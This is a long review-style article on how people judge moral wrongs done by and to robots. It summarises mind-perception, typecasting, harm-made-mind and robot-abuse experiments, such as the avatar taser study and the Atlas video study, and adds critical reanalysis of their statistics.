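# Moral consideration for robots: how people judge right and wrong when a robot acts or is acted upon

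## What it means to judge an action by a robot or toward a robot

Psychologists study how people judge right and wrong when a robot does something, or when somebody does something to a robot. Philosophers ask whether such judgments could be correct, and above all whether anyone can wrong a machine. Robots have worked in factories since the mid-1970s and have since moved into homes, where some keep people company as well as clean floors. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) cites industry figures that put worldwide sales of household and entertainment robots at 4.6 billion US dollars in 2019.

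In a moral situation, a robot can act or be acted upon. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) had people judge a robot that must decide whether to switch a runaway train from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. This robot is a moral agent, or at least a candidate. A moral agent is a being whose actions people can judge right or wrong, and whom they can blame or praise. If a man kicks a robot, the man is the agent, and the robot is in the place of the moral patient, the being to whom someone does right or wrong.

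Moral agents can do right or wrong, and moral patients can be wronged. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) traces this distinction back to Aristotle's time and illustrates the patient's side with a rifle. Whether it is wrong to fire depends on whether the gun points at an old tin can, a duck, a kitten or a schoolyard. Much of the dispute over kicked robots is about where a robot belongs on that list. Ordinary adults are both agents and patients, while a baby is a patient but hardly an agent. A robot might be the reverse, something that people blame but do not think they can wrong.

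### What people judge and what anyone owes

Kicking a robot raises three questions that people often confuse. Do onlookers judge the kick morally, or do they only mind the damage? If they judge it morally, do they judge it as they would a kick at a human? Does anyone actually owe the robot better treatment?

People can want someone punished for attacking a robot even when they mostly deny that the robot was hurt. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) recruited 156 American adults online to read about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Depending on the version, Drew was a human boy, a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the hurt at 2.27 for the boy, 0.76 for the robot and 0.86 for the bear. Yet they wanted Matt punished nearly as much for attacking the robot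 as for attacking the boy. Their punishment ratings were 0.37 points lower for the robot than for the boy, and 0.93 points lower for the bear. Reinecke and colleagues expressly set aside whether the participants owed the robot anything.

People give a being moral consideration when they take its treatment into account. A being has moral status if others owe it that consideration for its own sake, whether or not they give it. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) separates three questions: whether a robot *can* be a moral patient, which depends on properties such as a capacity for pain or pleasure; whether it *should* be one, which depends on what people owe it; and whether people *perceive* it as one. Banks's own research concerns perception.

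People's perceptions of mind are poor evidence of moral status. *Two minds vs two philosophies*, an essay on mind and morality, cites research in which people attributed less mind to a patient in a vegetative state than to someone who was dead. If intuition can be that wrong about humans, majority opinion does little to settle whether robots have moral status. Philosophical theories of moral status might settle the question.

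### What the measures can show

Most studies present participants with vignettes, which are short texts, pictures or videos of a situation, and ask for a rating. The wording of the rating matters. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) sorts the judgments into four classes. In an evaluation, a person calls something good or bad, and almost anything can be called bad, even a broken leg. In a norm judgment, the person decides whether an act is permissible, required or forbidden, typically before anyone has acted. In a wrongness judgment, the person identifies an act as an intentional violation of a moral norm. In a blame judgment, the person decides how much reproach the agent deserves.

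People distinguish how bad an action is from how morally wrong it is. Malle describes an experiment by Linke (2012) in which participants judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000. They called the theft less or more *bad* depending on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but the relationship made no difference to how *morally wrong* they found it. Wrongness depends on the agent's reasons. For example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he hurts her because he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

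Calling a robot's choice morally wrong assumes, at least for the sake of the question, that the robot meant to do it and had reasons. A participant who thinks the robot has no intentions or reasons has nothing to rate, but must still give a number. It helps to ask several questions, as Malle, Scheutz and colleagues did when they asked 316 people in two online experiments about permissibility, wrongness and blame. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people weigh mental states differently when judging wrongness, blame and punishment, and that this weight also varies with time pressure and culture. Since a robot's mental states are in doubt, a finding about blame may not carry over to punishment.

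Mind-perception scales consist of direct questions about the robot. A typical one is "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" The answers show which mental capacities people attribute to the robot, but not whether people think those capacities matter morally or whether the robot has them. The scales can also fail to separate one capacity from another. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a study of robots that make moral decisions, used a 17-item scale with separate parts for pain, experience, agency and consciousness. Answers to all the items were so closely related (Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, out of a maximum of 1) that the researchers averaged them into one score. Participants may simply have been reporting how much mind they saw in the robot overall.

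People give nothing up when they rate a robot, so some researchers make them choose instead. Reinecke and colleagues had children make donation choices involving a boy, a robot and other targets. In a study that LMU Munich described in a press release, participants decided whether to sacrifice a robot to save injured humans, and they were less willing to do so when the robot was described in more human terms. Such choices are a stronger test than ratings because they show how much people value the robot relative to something else they care about. However, the sacrifice is only imagined, and the choice alone does not reveal the reason for it.

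Answers to the most common question, how wrong it would be to harm the robot, don't show why people object to the harm. Someone who answers "very" may be concerned for the robot, for the owner who will have to pay for the damage, or about the sort of person who kicks things that look alive. Banks calls the concern direct when the robot has value in itself and indirect when its value comes from elsewhere, but a rating of wrongness doesn't distinguish between the two.

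There is some evidence that people's moral concern for a robot depends on more than the feelings they attribute to it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. Jennie, a robot puppy built for companionship, scored 16.87 for its capacity to feel pain and pleasure but 35.92 for moral patiency, which was measured by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 4.86 and 18.41. Part of this gap probably comes from how people use such scales, because even a rock scored 11.74 for moral patiency. But the rock's gap is at most about 8 points, while Jennie's is 19. To find out what explains Jennie's gap, a researcher has to ask further questions about suffering,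 ownership and the attacker's character.

### Agency and experience

Much of the later research builds on a one-page paper, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, in which Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people see minds along a single line, from less to more, or in some more complicated way. Their web survey included 13 characters: seven living humans, from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. The survey described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*).

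Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, and asked respondents to compare every pair of characters on it, with 78 comparisons per survey. Six more surveys covered personal judgments. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to compute each character's average on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, and identified two groups of capacities. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others, and accounted for 88% of the variation. *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, memory, planning, communication, thought, the recognition of emotion and a sense of right and wrong, and accounted for 8%.

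Adult humans scored high on both agency and experience, while babies and animals were rated as having experience but little agency. The robot Kismet showed the reverse pattern. From the original results, Ladak and colleagues placed its agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, and its experience at roughly the level of the dead woman's. God was the only other character rated as having agency but hardly any experience.

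One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated strongly with the characters' perceived agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with their perceived experience (r = 0.22). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with agency (r = 0.26). If people assign blame in proportion to perceived agency and avoid harming in proportion to perceived experience, and if they see robots as they saw Kismet, with some agency and almost no experience, then they should more readily blame a robot than see it as wronged.

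The argument's steps are sound, but its premises are weaker than the correlations suggest. The correlations are based on only 13 characters. All the comparisons were relative, so someone who thought it absurd to punish either a robot or a frog could only answer "both equally", and the data don't show that anyone thought Kismet deserved punishment. Agency includes the capacity for "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing", so part of its correlation with blame comes from how it was measured. The two dimensions also overlap a good deal, with consciousness loading 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

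The newer study by Ladak and colleagues, which covers machines that people know, broadly supports the prediction. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the AI systems on moral agency, at 54.58, about level with a chimpanzee, while all 14 systems scored below an ant on moral patiency. The evidence for the mechanism looks less clear. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest of the systems on mental agency but relatively low on moral agency. Across the systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as perceived agency did. The car's score also calls for some caution, because one of the two questions behind it was whether the entity would be "morally responsible" for a bad outcome. Malle points out that "responsible" can mean only that something caused the outcome, and a car can obviously cause a death.

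### Three theories about a harmed robot

Gray and Wegner's theory of moral typecasting builds on the agent-patient distinction. It holds that people understand a moral event as a pair, one party who acts and another who is acted upon, and that once they see someone in one role, they find it hard to see that person in the other. Agents therefore seem less sensitive to pain and victims less blameworthy. In one of Gray and Wegner's experiments, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cut Roger's leg. Sam and Roger were each either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held the young Sam less responsible than the adult Sam, and they thought the young Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of a related result, in which people held an adult who harms a baby more responsible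 than a baby who harms an adult. The effect was slightly larger in the replication than in the original (d = 0.95 against 0.80). This supports the result, but people could make the same judgment without typecasting, because adults really are more responsible than babies.

The bolder claim is that casting something as an agent or a patient changes how much mind people see in it. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, hold that moral judgment rests on a template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient. If people see an agent doing harm, they fill in a sufferer. Küster and Swiderska describe experiments by Ward and colleagues (2013) that fit this. Participants who read about someone deliberately harming a person in a vegetative state attributed more mind to the victim, and the same happened with a complex social robot. Psychologists call this effect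 the harm-made mind. On this theory, a robot that people already see as an agent should seem hard to hurt, but once they watch someone hurt it, it should seem more able to feel.

Dehumanisation theory predicts the opposite effect from the kick. To dehumanise a being is to deny it human qualities, and researchers distinguish likening people to animals, which denies them agency, from likening them to machines, which denies them experience. Küster and Swiderska cite a study of Italians who dehumanised Haitians in the animal way and Japanese people in the machine way. Both kinds reduced empathy, and with it the willingness to help after a natural disaster. A robot is already at the machine end, so if people treat it as an outsider to the human group, hostility should reduce any mind they see in it, while kindness should increase it. It is unclear, though, whether something that was never human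 can be dehumanised. Ward and colleagues found that harm *lowered* the mind people saw in a fully conscious human victim, and suggested that dehumanisation may apply to beings that have minds and not to robots.

The theories also make different predictions about agents. In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov and colleagues (2015) found in six studies that people attributed less agency to wrongdoers than to neutral or kind agents, as dehumanisation would predict but typecasting would not. Evidence about kindness distinguishes the theories less clearly. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe and colleagues (2017) found that people who imagined helping a robot saw more mind in it, which is also consistent with typecasting because a beneficiary is a patient too. The two theories make conflicting predictions only about cruelty, and Küster and Swiderska designed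 their test with a harmed face to compare those predictions.

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argued that people respond to computers, television and new media socially, as they respond to one another, and that age, education and reflection do not stop them. On this view, a robot with a face and a voice should get much the same response as a human victim, even from people who would deny that it feels anything. The claim has held up unevenly. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reached that conclusion about "Computers Are Social Actors", the research programme behind the media equation. *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, records that Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) failed to reproduce a related finding with a robot.

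Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, offer a rival explanation for the responses that do appear. They propose that a social robot depicts a social agent, somewhat as a puppet does. If they are right, an onlooker who sees a robot kicked can wince on behalf of the character it portrays while knowing that the kick hurt nobody. A wince or a raised heart rate would then be weak evidence that she considers the machine itself a moral patient.

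## The avatar experiment: threat and kindness toward a human or a robotic face

To compare typecasting with dehumanisation, Küster and Swiderska made eight pictures of a hand and a face. The hand either points a taser at the face or holds out a flower to it. The face belongs to a computer-generated avatar that looks either human or robotic, and in half of the pictures the face has a moderately severe burn on one side. Each participant saw one picture, picked at random, and answered questions about the face and the intention behind the gesture.

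Earlier researchers had mostly used written stories. Someone who reads that a robot has a facial wound may imagine something quite unlike a wound on a human, but here participants could see the wound. Both avatars also have the same neutral expression. Participants still had to guess how the burn came about and decide whether the human-looking avatar stood for a person or was just a more lifelike artificial figure. If some took it for an artificial figure, the experiment probably understates how differently people judge the treatment of humans and robots.

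Küster and Swiderska recruited 298 people online, 217 through the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower for a dollar each and the rest without pay. They excluded 45, nearly all for not finishing. That left 253 (162 women, average age 38), more than the 245 they had calculated they needed to detect a small to medium effect. They submitted the paper in October 2019, so participants gave their answers before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. In a follow-up with 28 participants, everyone recognised the weapon and the flower, and 27 read the gestures as hostile and friendly.

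### The right-wrong contrast

Participants rated how morally right or wrong the intended action was, from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The right-wrong contrast is the rating of the kind act minus the rating of the hostile act toward the same target.

| Target | Threat (taser) | Kindness (flower) | Right-wrong contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human avatar | 2.29 | 5.07 | 2.78 |
| Robotic avatar | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.72 |

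The contrast was almost four times as large for the human avatar. Küster and Swiderska found a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of swapping the taser for the flower depended on whose face it was (F(1,245) = 27.70, p < .001). The interaction accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared = .10). Most of the difference came from the threat. Participants rated the taser 1.34 points less wrong when it pointed at the robot, and the flower 0.72 points less right. The burn hardly changed the contrast, which was 2.60 with the burn and 2.91 without it for the human avatar, and 0.67 and 0.78 for the robotic avatar.

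Küster and Swiderska find it remarkable that people distinguish between right and wrong actions toward a robot at all. However, they report no separate test of the robotic avatar's 0.72-point difference, and an interaction can be large even if one of its two contrasts is only noise. The difference can be tested approximately using the published averages and standard deviations (1.70 for the threat, 1.41 for the kindness). If the 253 participants were spread evenly, with about 63 in each of the four groups, the standard error of the robot's contrast is √(1.70²/63 + 1.41²/63), or about 0.28. Dividing 0.72 by 0.28 gives a t of about 2.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about .01 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points. The paper does not report these estimates. The assumption of equal groups seems safe, because it also yields an F of about 28.5 for the interaction, close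 to the published 27.70.

So the robot's contrast is probably real. In standard deviations it is about 0.46, against 1.85 for the human avatar.

Participants clearly rated the flower above the taser, but their ratings don't show that they thought it wrong to threaten the robot. The threat's average rating was 3.63, below the scale's midpoint of 4. On the same assumption of equal groups, however, the 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to just over 4, so it includes the midpoint. The interval for the flower starts almost exactly at 4. Some participants may have thought the threat seriously wrong while others chose the midpoint because they saw no moral question in it. Ratings of the threatened robot varied slightly more than those in the other three groups, which would fit such a split.

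A few of the minor p-values in the paper don't match their test statistics. For example, Küster and Swiderska report F = 3.82 with p = .216 for the effect of intention on the emotions people attributed to the avatar, but the p-value for that F should be about .05. The p-value for the central interaction does match its test statistic.

### One moral standard or two

Küster and Swiderska take the larger contrast to mean that people are biased toward fellow humans and apply higher moral standards when the victim looks more human.

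A simpler explanation may be that people apply the same standard to everyone, judging an act wrong to the extent that it hurts its target and right to the extent that it does the target good. If they also think that a taser hurts a machine less than a human, and that a flower pleases it less, their judgments will follow exactly the pattern in the table. A single standard also explains why it is worse to stamp on a foot than on an empty boot. The idea fits the template of agent and suffering patient that Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed.

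Participants rated the human avatar's capacity for pain at about 5.1 out of 7 and the robot's at about 2.3, averaged over the four versions of each face. Küster and Swiderska didn't test whether this gap explains the gap in moral ratings. They could have tried, at least for the taser, since each participant rated both pain and wrongness. For the flower, they would also have needed to ask how much the avatar would enjoy it.

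Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Participants in two online experiments (429 in the first, 677 in the second) read about a robot called George and a man called Dr Richardson. In one version Dr Richardson regularly stabs George's sensors with a scalpel, and in the other he regularly oils George's circuits. Half of the participants read that George can detect and show emotions, and the other half that he has no emotional abilities. Participants rated the emotional George as more capable of pain, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. If people judge wrongness by how much the victim suffers, they should also have found it worse to stab the emotional George.

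George's emotional abilities made stabbing him seem only slightly more wrong, if at all. The right-wrong contrast was larger for the emotional George in both experiments, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .079 and p = .082). Wieringa and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence that his emotional abilities make stabbing him more wrong. That is a fair description of each experiment taken alone, but two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. Combining them with Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about .01, as a rough calculation from the published figures. The effect is still very small (partial eta squared of .007 and .004), so perceived pain may influence judgments of wrongness without being the main influence on them.

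The overall size of George's contrast is harder to explain, whether people hold robots to a lower standard or judge wrongness by felt pain. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), participants rated the stabbing at 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and the oiling at 5.14 and 5.15. The differences were 2.81 and 2.43, close to the human avatar's 2.78. Yet George had no human face, and participants mostly denied that he could feel pain, giving him average ratings between 1.3 and 3.0, much like the robotic avatar's.

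The acts themselves probably explain much of this. A scalpel in the sensors damages a robot and oil is good for it, whereas the taser in the picture has not been fired and a flower has no obvious use to a robot. People can think an act is bad for a machine without thinking it hurts, just as running without oil is bad for a car. If the single standard concerns harm and benefit in this wider sense, George's results fit it fairly well. The comparison is loose, however, because Wieringa and colleagues used text instead of pictures and had no human victim. People might have rated the stabbing of a human close to 1. Their participants may also have been judging Dr Richardson's character, since they thought him less caring and helpful in general when he stabbed the robot.

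The stabbing might also partly wrong a human, George's creator. In the first experiment, Dr Richardson stabs George because he envies the creator, so a participant could object on the creator's behalf. In the second, Wieringa and colleagues made Dr Richardson the creator, and he stabs George because he is bored with the upkeep. Participants judged this stabbing slightly less wrong, but still clearly wrong. Other details of the story also changed, so the small drop may be unrelated to who created George.

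To find out whether people judge the treatment of humans and robots by one standard or two, a researcher would have to vary the victim's appearance and the pain it feels independently. Participants could see a human or a robotic face and read that the act will cause severe pain, mild pain or none. The story could say that the human who feels no pain is under anaesthetic, and that the robot's builders gave it the capacity to feel pain. The researcher would then plot how wrong participants judge the act to be against how much pain the victim feels. If people have one standard, humans and robots will lie on the same line, and acts against robots are ordinarily judged less harshly only because people assume robots feel little or no pain. If people have a higher standard for humans, there will be two lines, and the same amount of pain will make the act seem more wrong when the victim has a human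 face.

It is hard to get participants to believe that a robot feels pain. Ratings of Wieringa and colleagues' emotional George never averaged above 3 out of 7, so the experiment would need to measure how much pain participants attribute to each victim, regardless of what the story says. It should also include kind acts that suit their recipients, such as repairing the robot, and let participants answer that an act raises no moral question. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

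It would also need more than two faces. Küster and Swiderska's phrase "more human-like victims" suggests that the moral standard rises gradually with human likeness, but two avatars can't show a gradient. *Seeing Minds in Others* found that people attributed no more mind to a humanoid robot than to a mechanical one, and that attributed mind rose only once the image included human features. Moral ratings may have a similar threshold, in which case they would depend on whether the victim counts as human, not on how closely it resembles one.

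### What the burn did to perceived mind

Küster and Swiderska used the burn and the gesture to distinguish between the theories. Under the typecasting account, people should attribute more mind to the robot after the burn but less to the human, just as they attributed less to a conscious victim of harm in Ward and colleagues' work. Under the dehumanisation account, they should attribute less mind to both. Küster and Swiderska measured perceived mind with seven items on experience, such as fear, hunger and pleasure, and two on consciousness. They left out agency because they regard it as a property of those who act.

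Participants rated burned avatars higher in mind than unburned ones (F(1,245) = 6.82, p = .01), and human avatars much higher than robotic ones. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference (p = .113). The burn result contradicted both accounts' predictions, because burning did not lower mind ratings for either avatar.

Küster and Swiderska conclude that the burn raised attributed mind for both avatars, on the grounds that its effect did not differ significantly between them (p = .139). But a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The averages for the individual pictures suggest caution:

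| Target and gesture | Mind, no burn | Mind, burn | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic avatar, taser | 2.00 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| Robotic avatar, flower | 2.26 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| Human avatar, taser | 4.19 | 4.42 | 0.23 |
| Human avatar, flower | 4.05 | 5.37 | 1.32 |

The robot gained about 0.2 points on average. With some 32 people per picture, the standard error is also about 0.2 (again calculated from the published figures), so the gain could easily be chance. Most of the overall effect comes from one picture, in which somebody offers a burned human a flower. Perhaps participants saw this as a person consoling a victim, which drew their attention to the victim's feelings. The experiment offers little support for the idea that a wound leads people to see a mind in a *robot*.

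The gesture did affect dehumanisation, which Küster and Swiderska measured with five items, including ones about treating the avatar as an object or as a means to an end. Scores were lower with the flower than with the taser, by about 1.3 points for the human avatar and 1.1 for the robot (F(1,245) = 42.02, partial eta squared .15). They interpret this as kindness reducing dehumanisation, but the taser may have increased it instead. Every picture contained one or the other, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a picture with no gesture. The items are also ambiguous. Pointing a taser at somebody arguably treats him as an object, so participants who agreed with that item may have been describing the attacker's attitude and not their own. Dehumanisation also appears when the robot is the attacker, according to *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020).

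#### Pain and empathy as intermediate steps

Küster and Swiderska used mediation analysis to examine how the burn raised attributed mind. This method splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Their intermediate variables were the avatar's perceived capacity for pain and the participant's own empathy, which they measured with items such as "I could share [Ann's] feelings". The burn raised attributed mind by about half a point. On their estimates, 0.30 points passed through pain and 0.25 through empathy, and the remainder was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar for the gap of about 2.1 points between the human and the robot, where pain accounted for 1.00 and empathy for 0.71, but a small part of the gap remained.

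The analysis assumes but doesn't establish that people who see a burned face first think its owner can feel pain, then feel for the owner, and so come to see more of a mind there. Küster and Swiderska randomised only the pictures, and they measured perceived pain, empathy and perceived mind with the same questionnaire. Seeing a mind in the avatar would also lead people to think it can feel pain and to empathise with it, which would produce the same correlations. Pain is also one of the capacities that make up experience in the original work on mind perception, so the finding that perceived pain explains perceived experience is close to circular.

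Küster and Swiderska are unsure whether pain and empathy are distinct enough to tell apart, and they call these results exploratory. They also question whether pain is as central as earlier researchers claimed, because people may have to care about a vulnerable being before its pain affects their judgment.

The same model failed for intention, where neither pain nor empathy mediated any effect. Küster and Swiderska then held both constant and found that participants attributed slightly more mind with kindness than with hostility (3.55 against 3.25), and that lower dehumanisation could account for the difference. They ran this analysis only after the planned one had found nothing, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment. All of these analyses have attributed mind as their outcome, so none explains why participants thought it more wrong to threaten the human.

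### The harm-made mind and attempts to replicate it

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) reported the first evidence for the harm-made mind from five experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind*. They regarded the effect as an intuitive error in which people infer a victim from an apparent wrong.

In their story about the vegetative patient, a nurse deliberately unplugs the food supply. Their robot was George, which Wieringa and colleagues later borrowed. Participants also attributed more mind to a corpse when somebody harmed it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants thought these victims more capable of pain, hunger, emotion, self-control and planning. But participants attributed less mind to Sharon, the conscious victim, when her boss physically abused her than when the boss behaved normally, and they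 also thought her less able to feel pain.

Before they varied intentions, Swiderska and Küster (2018) tested the effect of a facial wound alone in *Avatars in Pain*. The wound led people to attribute more experience and agency to both robotic and human-like avatars, however much mind they attributed to the unharmed versions. Perceived pain accounted for the increase in experience, and pain and empathy together accounted for the increase in agency. The pictures didn't have to suggest an attacker, so it seems visible damage can be enough. This is a problem for the explanation that people perceive a victim because they perceive a villain. The later experiment adds to the problem, because the burn had an effect there too and the taser didn't.

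Neither avatar experiment reproduced the loss of perceived mind seen with Sharon. Participants attributed more mind to the human avatar when it was wounded. One reason may be that, in the 2020 experiment, they rated the unburned human avatar's mind at only about 4.1 out of 7, which is low for an ordinary adult and leaves room for an increase. The low rating would also fit the worry that some participants did not see the avatar as a person.

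Wieringa and colleagues tried to repeat the George experiment as closely as possible, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, in August and October 2020. They found the effect on pain again, but it was much smaller than in the original. In their first experiment, the George who could show emotions scored 2.95 for capacity to feel pain when stabbed and 2.61 when oiled. Harm accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in these ratings. They did not find the wider effect, as participants attributed no more mind overall to a stabbed robot than to an oiled one (differences of −0.05 and −0.01 points).

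Two opposing effects could produce a null result like this, and Wieringa and colleagues believe they did. In their mediation analysis, stabbing the robot led people to attribute more mind to it by way of perceived pain (by 0.13 and 0.20 points), but its direct effect was to lower that attribution (by 0.18 and 0.21). They suggest that people automatically see a victim and then, on reflection, deny the robot a mind, perhaps to justify the harm. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) reports a similar pattern for liking. Empathy made people like a robot in a harmful situation more, but the situation's remaining effect on liking was negative.

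The negative effect on mind may be an artefact, however. Some people see more mind in robots than others do, and they give higher ratings for pain and for everything else. Suppose that the stabbing raises pain ratings and changes nothing else. A participant who rates the robot's pain at 3 after the stabbing might have rated it at 2 without it, so she generally sees less mind in robots than a participant who gives the oiled George a 3. Researchers estimate the direct effect by comparing participants with equal pain ratings, such as these two, so the stabbed robot will appear to have lost mind although nobody has dehumanised it. To show real dehumanisation, researchers would need to change people's judgments of pain and mind separately, or test Wieringa and colleagues' suggestion by having some participants answer under time pressure, before they can reflect.

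A weaker effect of kindness in the avatar experiment is also consistent with earlier work. As Wieringa and colleagues point out, participants in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* saw more mind in a robot after a repair only when they imagined doing the repair themselves, not when they imagined watching it. Everyone who saw the flower in the avatar experiment was likewise only watching.

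The wording of a story can itself affect people's judgments, as in research on the claim that people attribute less mind to vegetative patients than to the dead. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2015), in *More Dead than Dead*, noticed that in the original story, the patient's "entire brain was destroyed", except for the part that kept him breathing. When they dropped the sentence about his brain, his average rating for mind rose from −1.50 to −0.23 on a scale from −3 to 3, though the dead man still scored higher, at 0.43. They then suspected that readers asked whether the dead man "has a personality" were thinking of him as he had been in life. So they added "After his death" or "After his accident" to each statement, and people no longer attributed more mind to the dead.

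A similar objection to Ward and colleagues' story about George, which credited him with "surprising emotional capabilities", turned out to be less serious. Wieringa and colleagues found no evidence that stabbing raised perceived pain more for a George with emotional abilities than for one without them.

Researchers have scrutinized the moral contrast between the human and the robotic avatar less than the harm-made mind. In a 2016 conference abstract, Küster and Świderska had already described "a certain degree of moral consideration" for robots that people treat well or badly, with systematic differences from humans, but the abstract gives no figures. No direct replication of the 2020 comparison seems to exist. It is also unclear whether the result would hold for a robot that people can meet in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), a robot's behaviour and how researchers framed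 the robot influenced how much mind people attributed to it in virtual environments, but not in the real world.

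## Videos, stories and surveys about mistreated robots

The avatar experiment used still pictures of a threat that nobody carried out. In June 2019, the studio Corridor Digital published a video in which a group of men insult, kick and finally shoot at Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, until it turns on them. Nearly everyone thought the robot was real, but it was computer-generated. The studio had filmed the scene with a human actor in the robot's place and then laid the robot over his movements, so there were two recordings of the same violence, one with a human victim and one with a robot.

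Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut each recording into 16 clips, 14 in which the men abuse the victim and two in which the victim fights back. The researchers recruited 166 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and excluded 39 who already knew the video or found the clips unrealistic. Of the remaining 127 participants, 59 watched the human victim and 68 watched the robot. After each clip, they chose a word for the behaviour, from "forbidden" (1), "unacceptable" (2) and "frowned upon" (3) through "discretionary" (4) to "required" (7).

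| Clips | Human in the victim's role | Robot in the victim's role | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 clips of abuse | 2.40 | 2.53 | .275 |
| 2 clips of fighting back | 3.74 | 2.99 | .003 |

Participants disapproved of the abuse about equally whether the victim was a robot or a human. The clips ranged from insults such as "You are completely useless!" to gunfire, but Bartneck and Keijsers found no sign that the type of victim mattered more in some clips than in others. They conclude that people consider mistreating a robot as immoral as abusing a human. But when the victim fought back, participants found the same blows less acceptable from the robot than from the human.

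### Why the clips and the avatars disagree

In the avatar experiment, people judged a threat 1.34 points less wrong when the face was robotic. The gap here is 0.13 points. With 127 people, a small difference could easily go undetected, but one as large as the avatar gap rarely would. The 95% confidence interval for the gap here, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about −0.1 to 0.4 points. Its upper end is about 0.55 standard deviations, compared with nearly 0.9 for the avatar gap.

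The exclusions narrowed the gap somewhat. With everyone included, the averages are 2.41 for the human and 2.61 for the robot (p = .076), which is still a small gap. The excluded people who had watched the robot must have averaged about 3, so those who saw through the animation, or already knew it, were more lenient. The excluded participants were also less inclined to anthropomorphise in general.

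The two teams also asked different questions. One asked how acceptable the abuse was, which Malle calls a norm judgment. People can find abuse unacceptable for indirect reasons, such as the damage to expensive equipment. Participants' answers correlated with how violent, abusive and intentionally harmful the behaviour looked (all correlations above 0.63), and men who lash out with hockey sticks look violent whatever they hit. Küster and Swiderska asked how morally right or wrong the act was. Participants could object to the taser for the same indirect reasons, but they had fewer of them because nothing in the picture has been damaged yet.

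The robot in the clips also moves exactly as the human actor did, stumbling, staggering and repeatedly trying to pick up its box, whereas the robotic avatar is a motionless face with a neutral expression. If purposeful movement makes people see a victim, the clips would close much of the gap between human and robot. Doubts about the human version may also have narrowed the gap, because 23 of the 34 people who found the material unrealistic had watched the human. Those who stayed in the sample may have had milder doubts of the same kind, and an average of 2.40 is rather lenient for a series in which men beat and shoot at somebody.

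Participants may also have adjusted the scale to the clips they watched. Someone who sees 14 clips of robot abuse can save "forbidden" for the gunshot and use "frowned upon" for the insults, and someone who sees 14 clips of human abuse can do the same. The two averages would then be similar even if everyone would say, when asked to compare, that shooting at the human is far worse. Participants in the avatar experiment judged a single picture, so they had no series to adjust to. A researcher could test this explanation by showing the same people both versions and asking how acceptable and how wrong the acts are.

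The clips in which the victims fight back give some reason to doubt that participants thought the human and the robot equally wronged. People usually excuse some violence by someone who has been provoked, so if participants had thought both victims equally wronged, we would expect them to make the same allowance for both. But they rated the human's retaliation 1.34 points more acceptable than the abuse, and the robot's only 0.46 points more. Bartneck and Keijsers warn against comparing abuse with retaliation, because the clips differ in number and severity. That is a good reason not to read much into either increase alone, but the two increases can be compared because both groups watched the same scenes.

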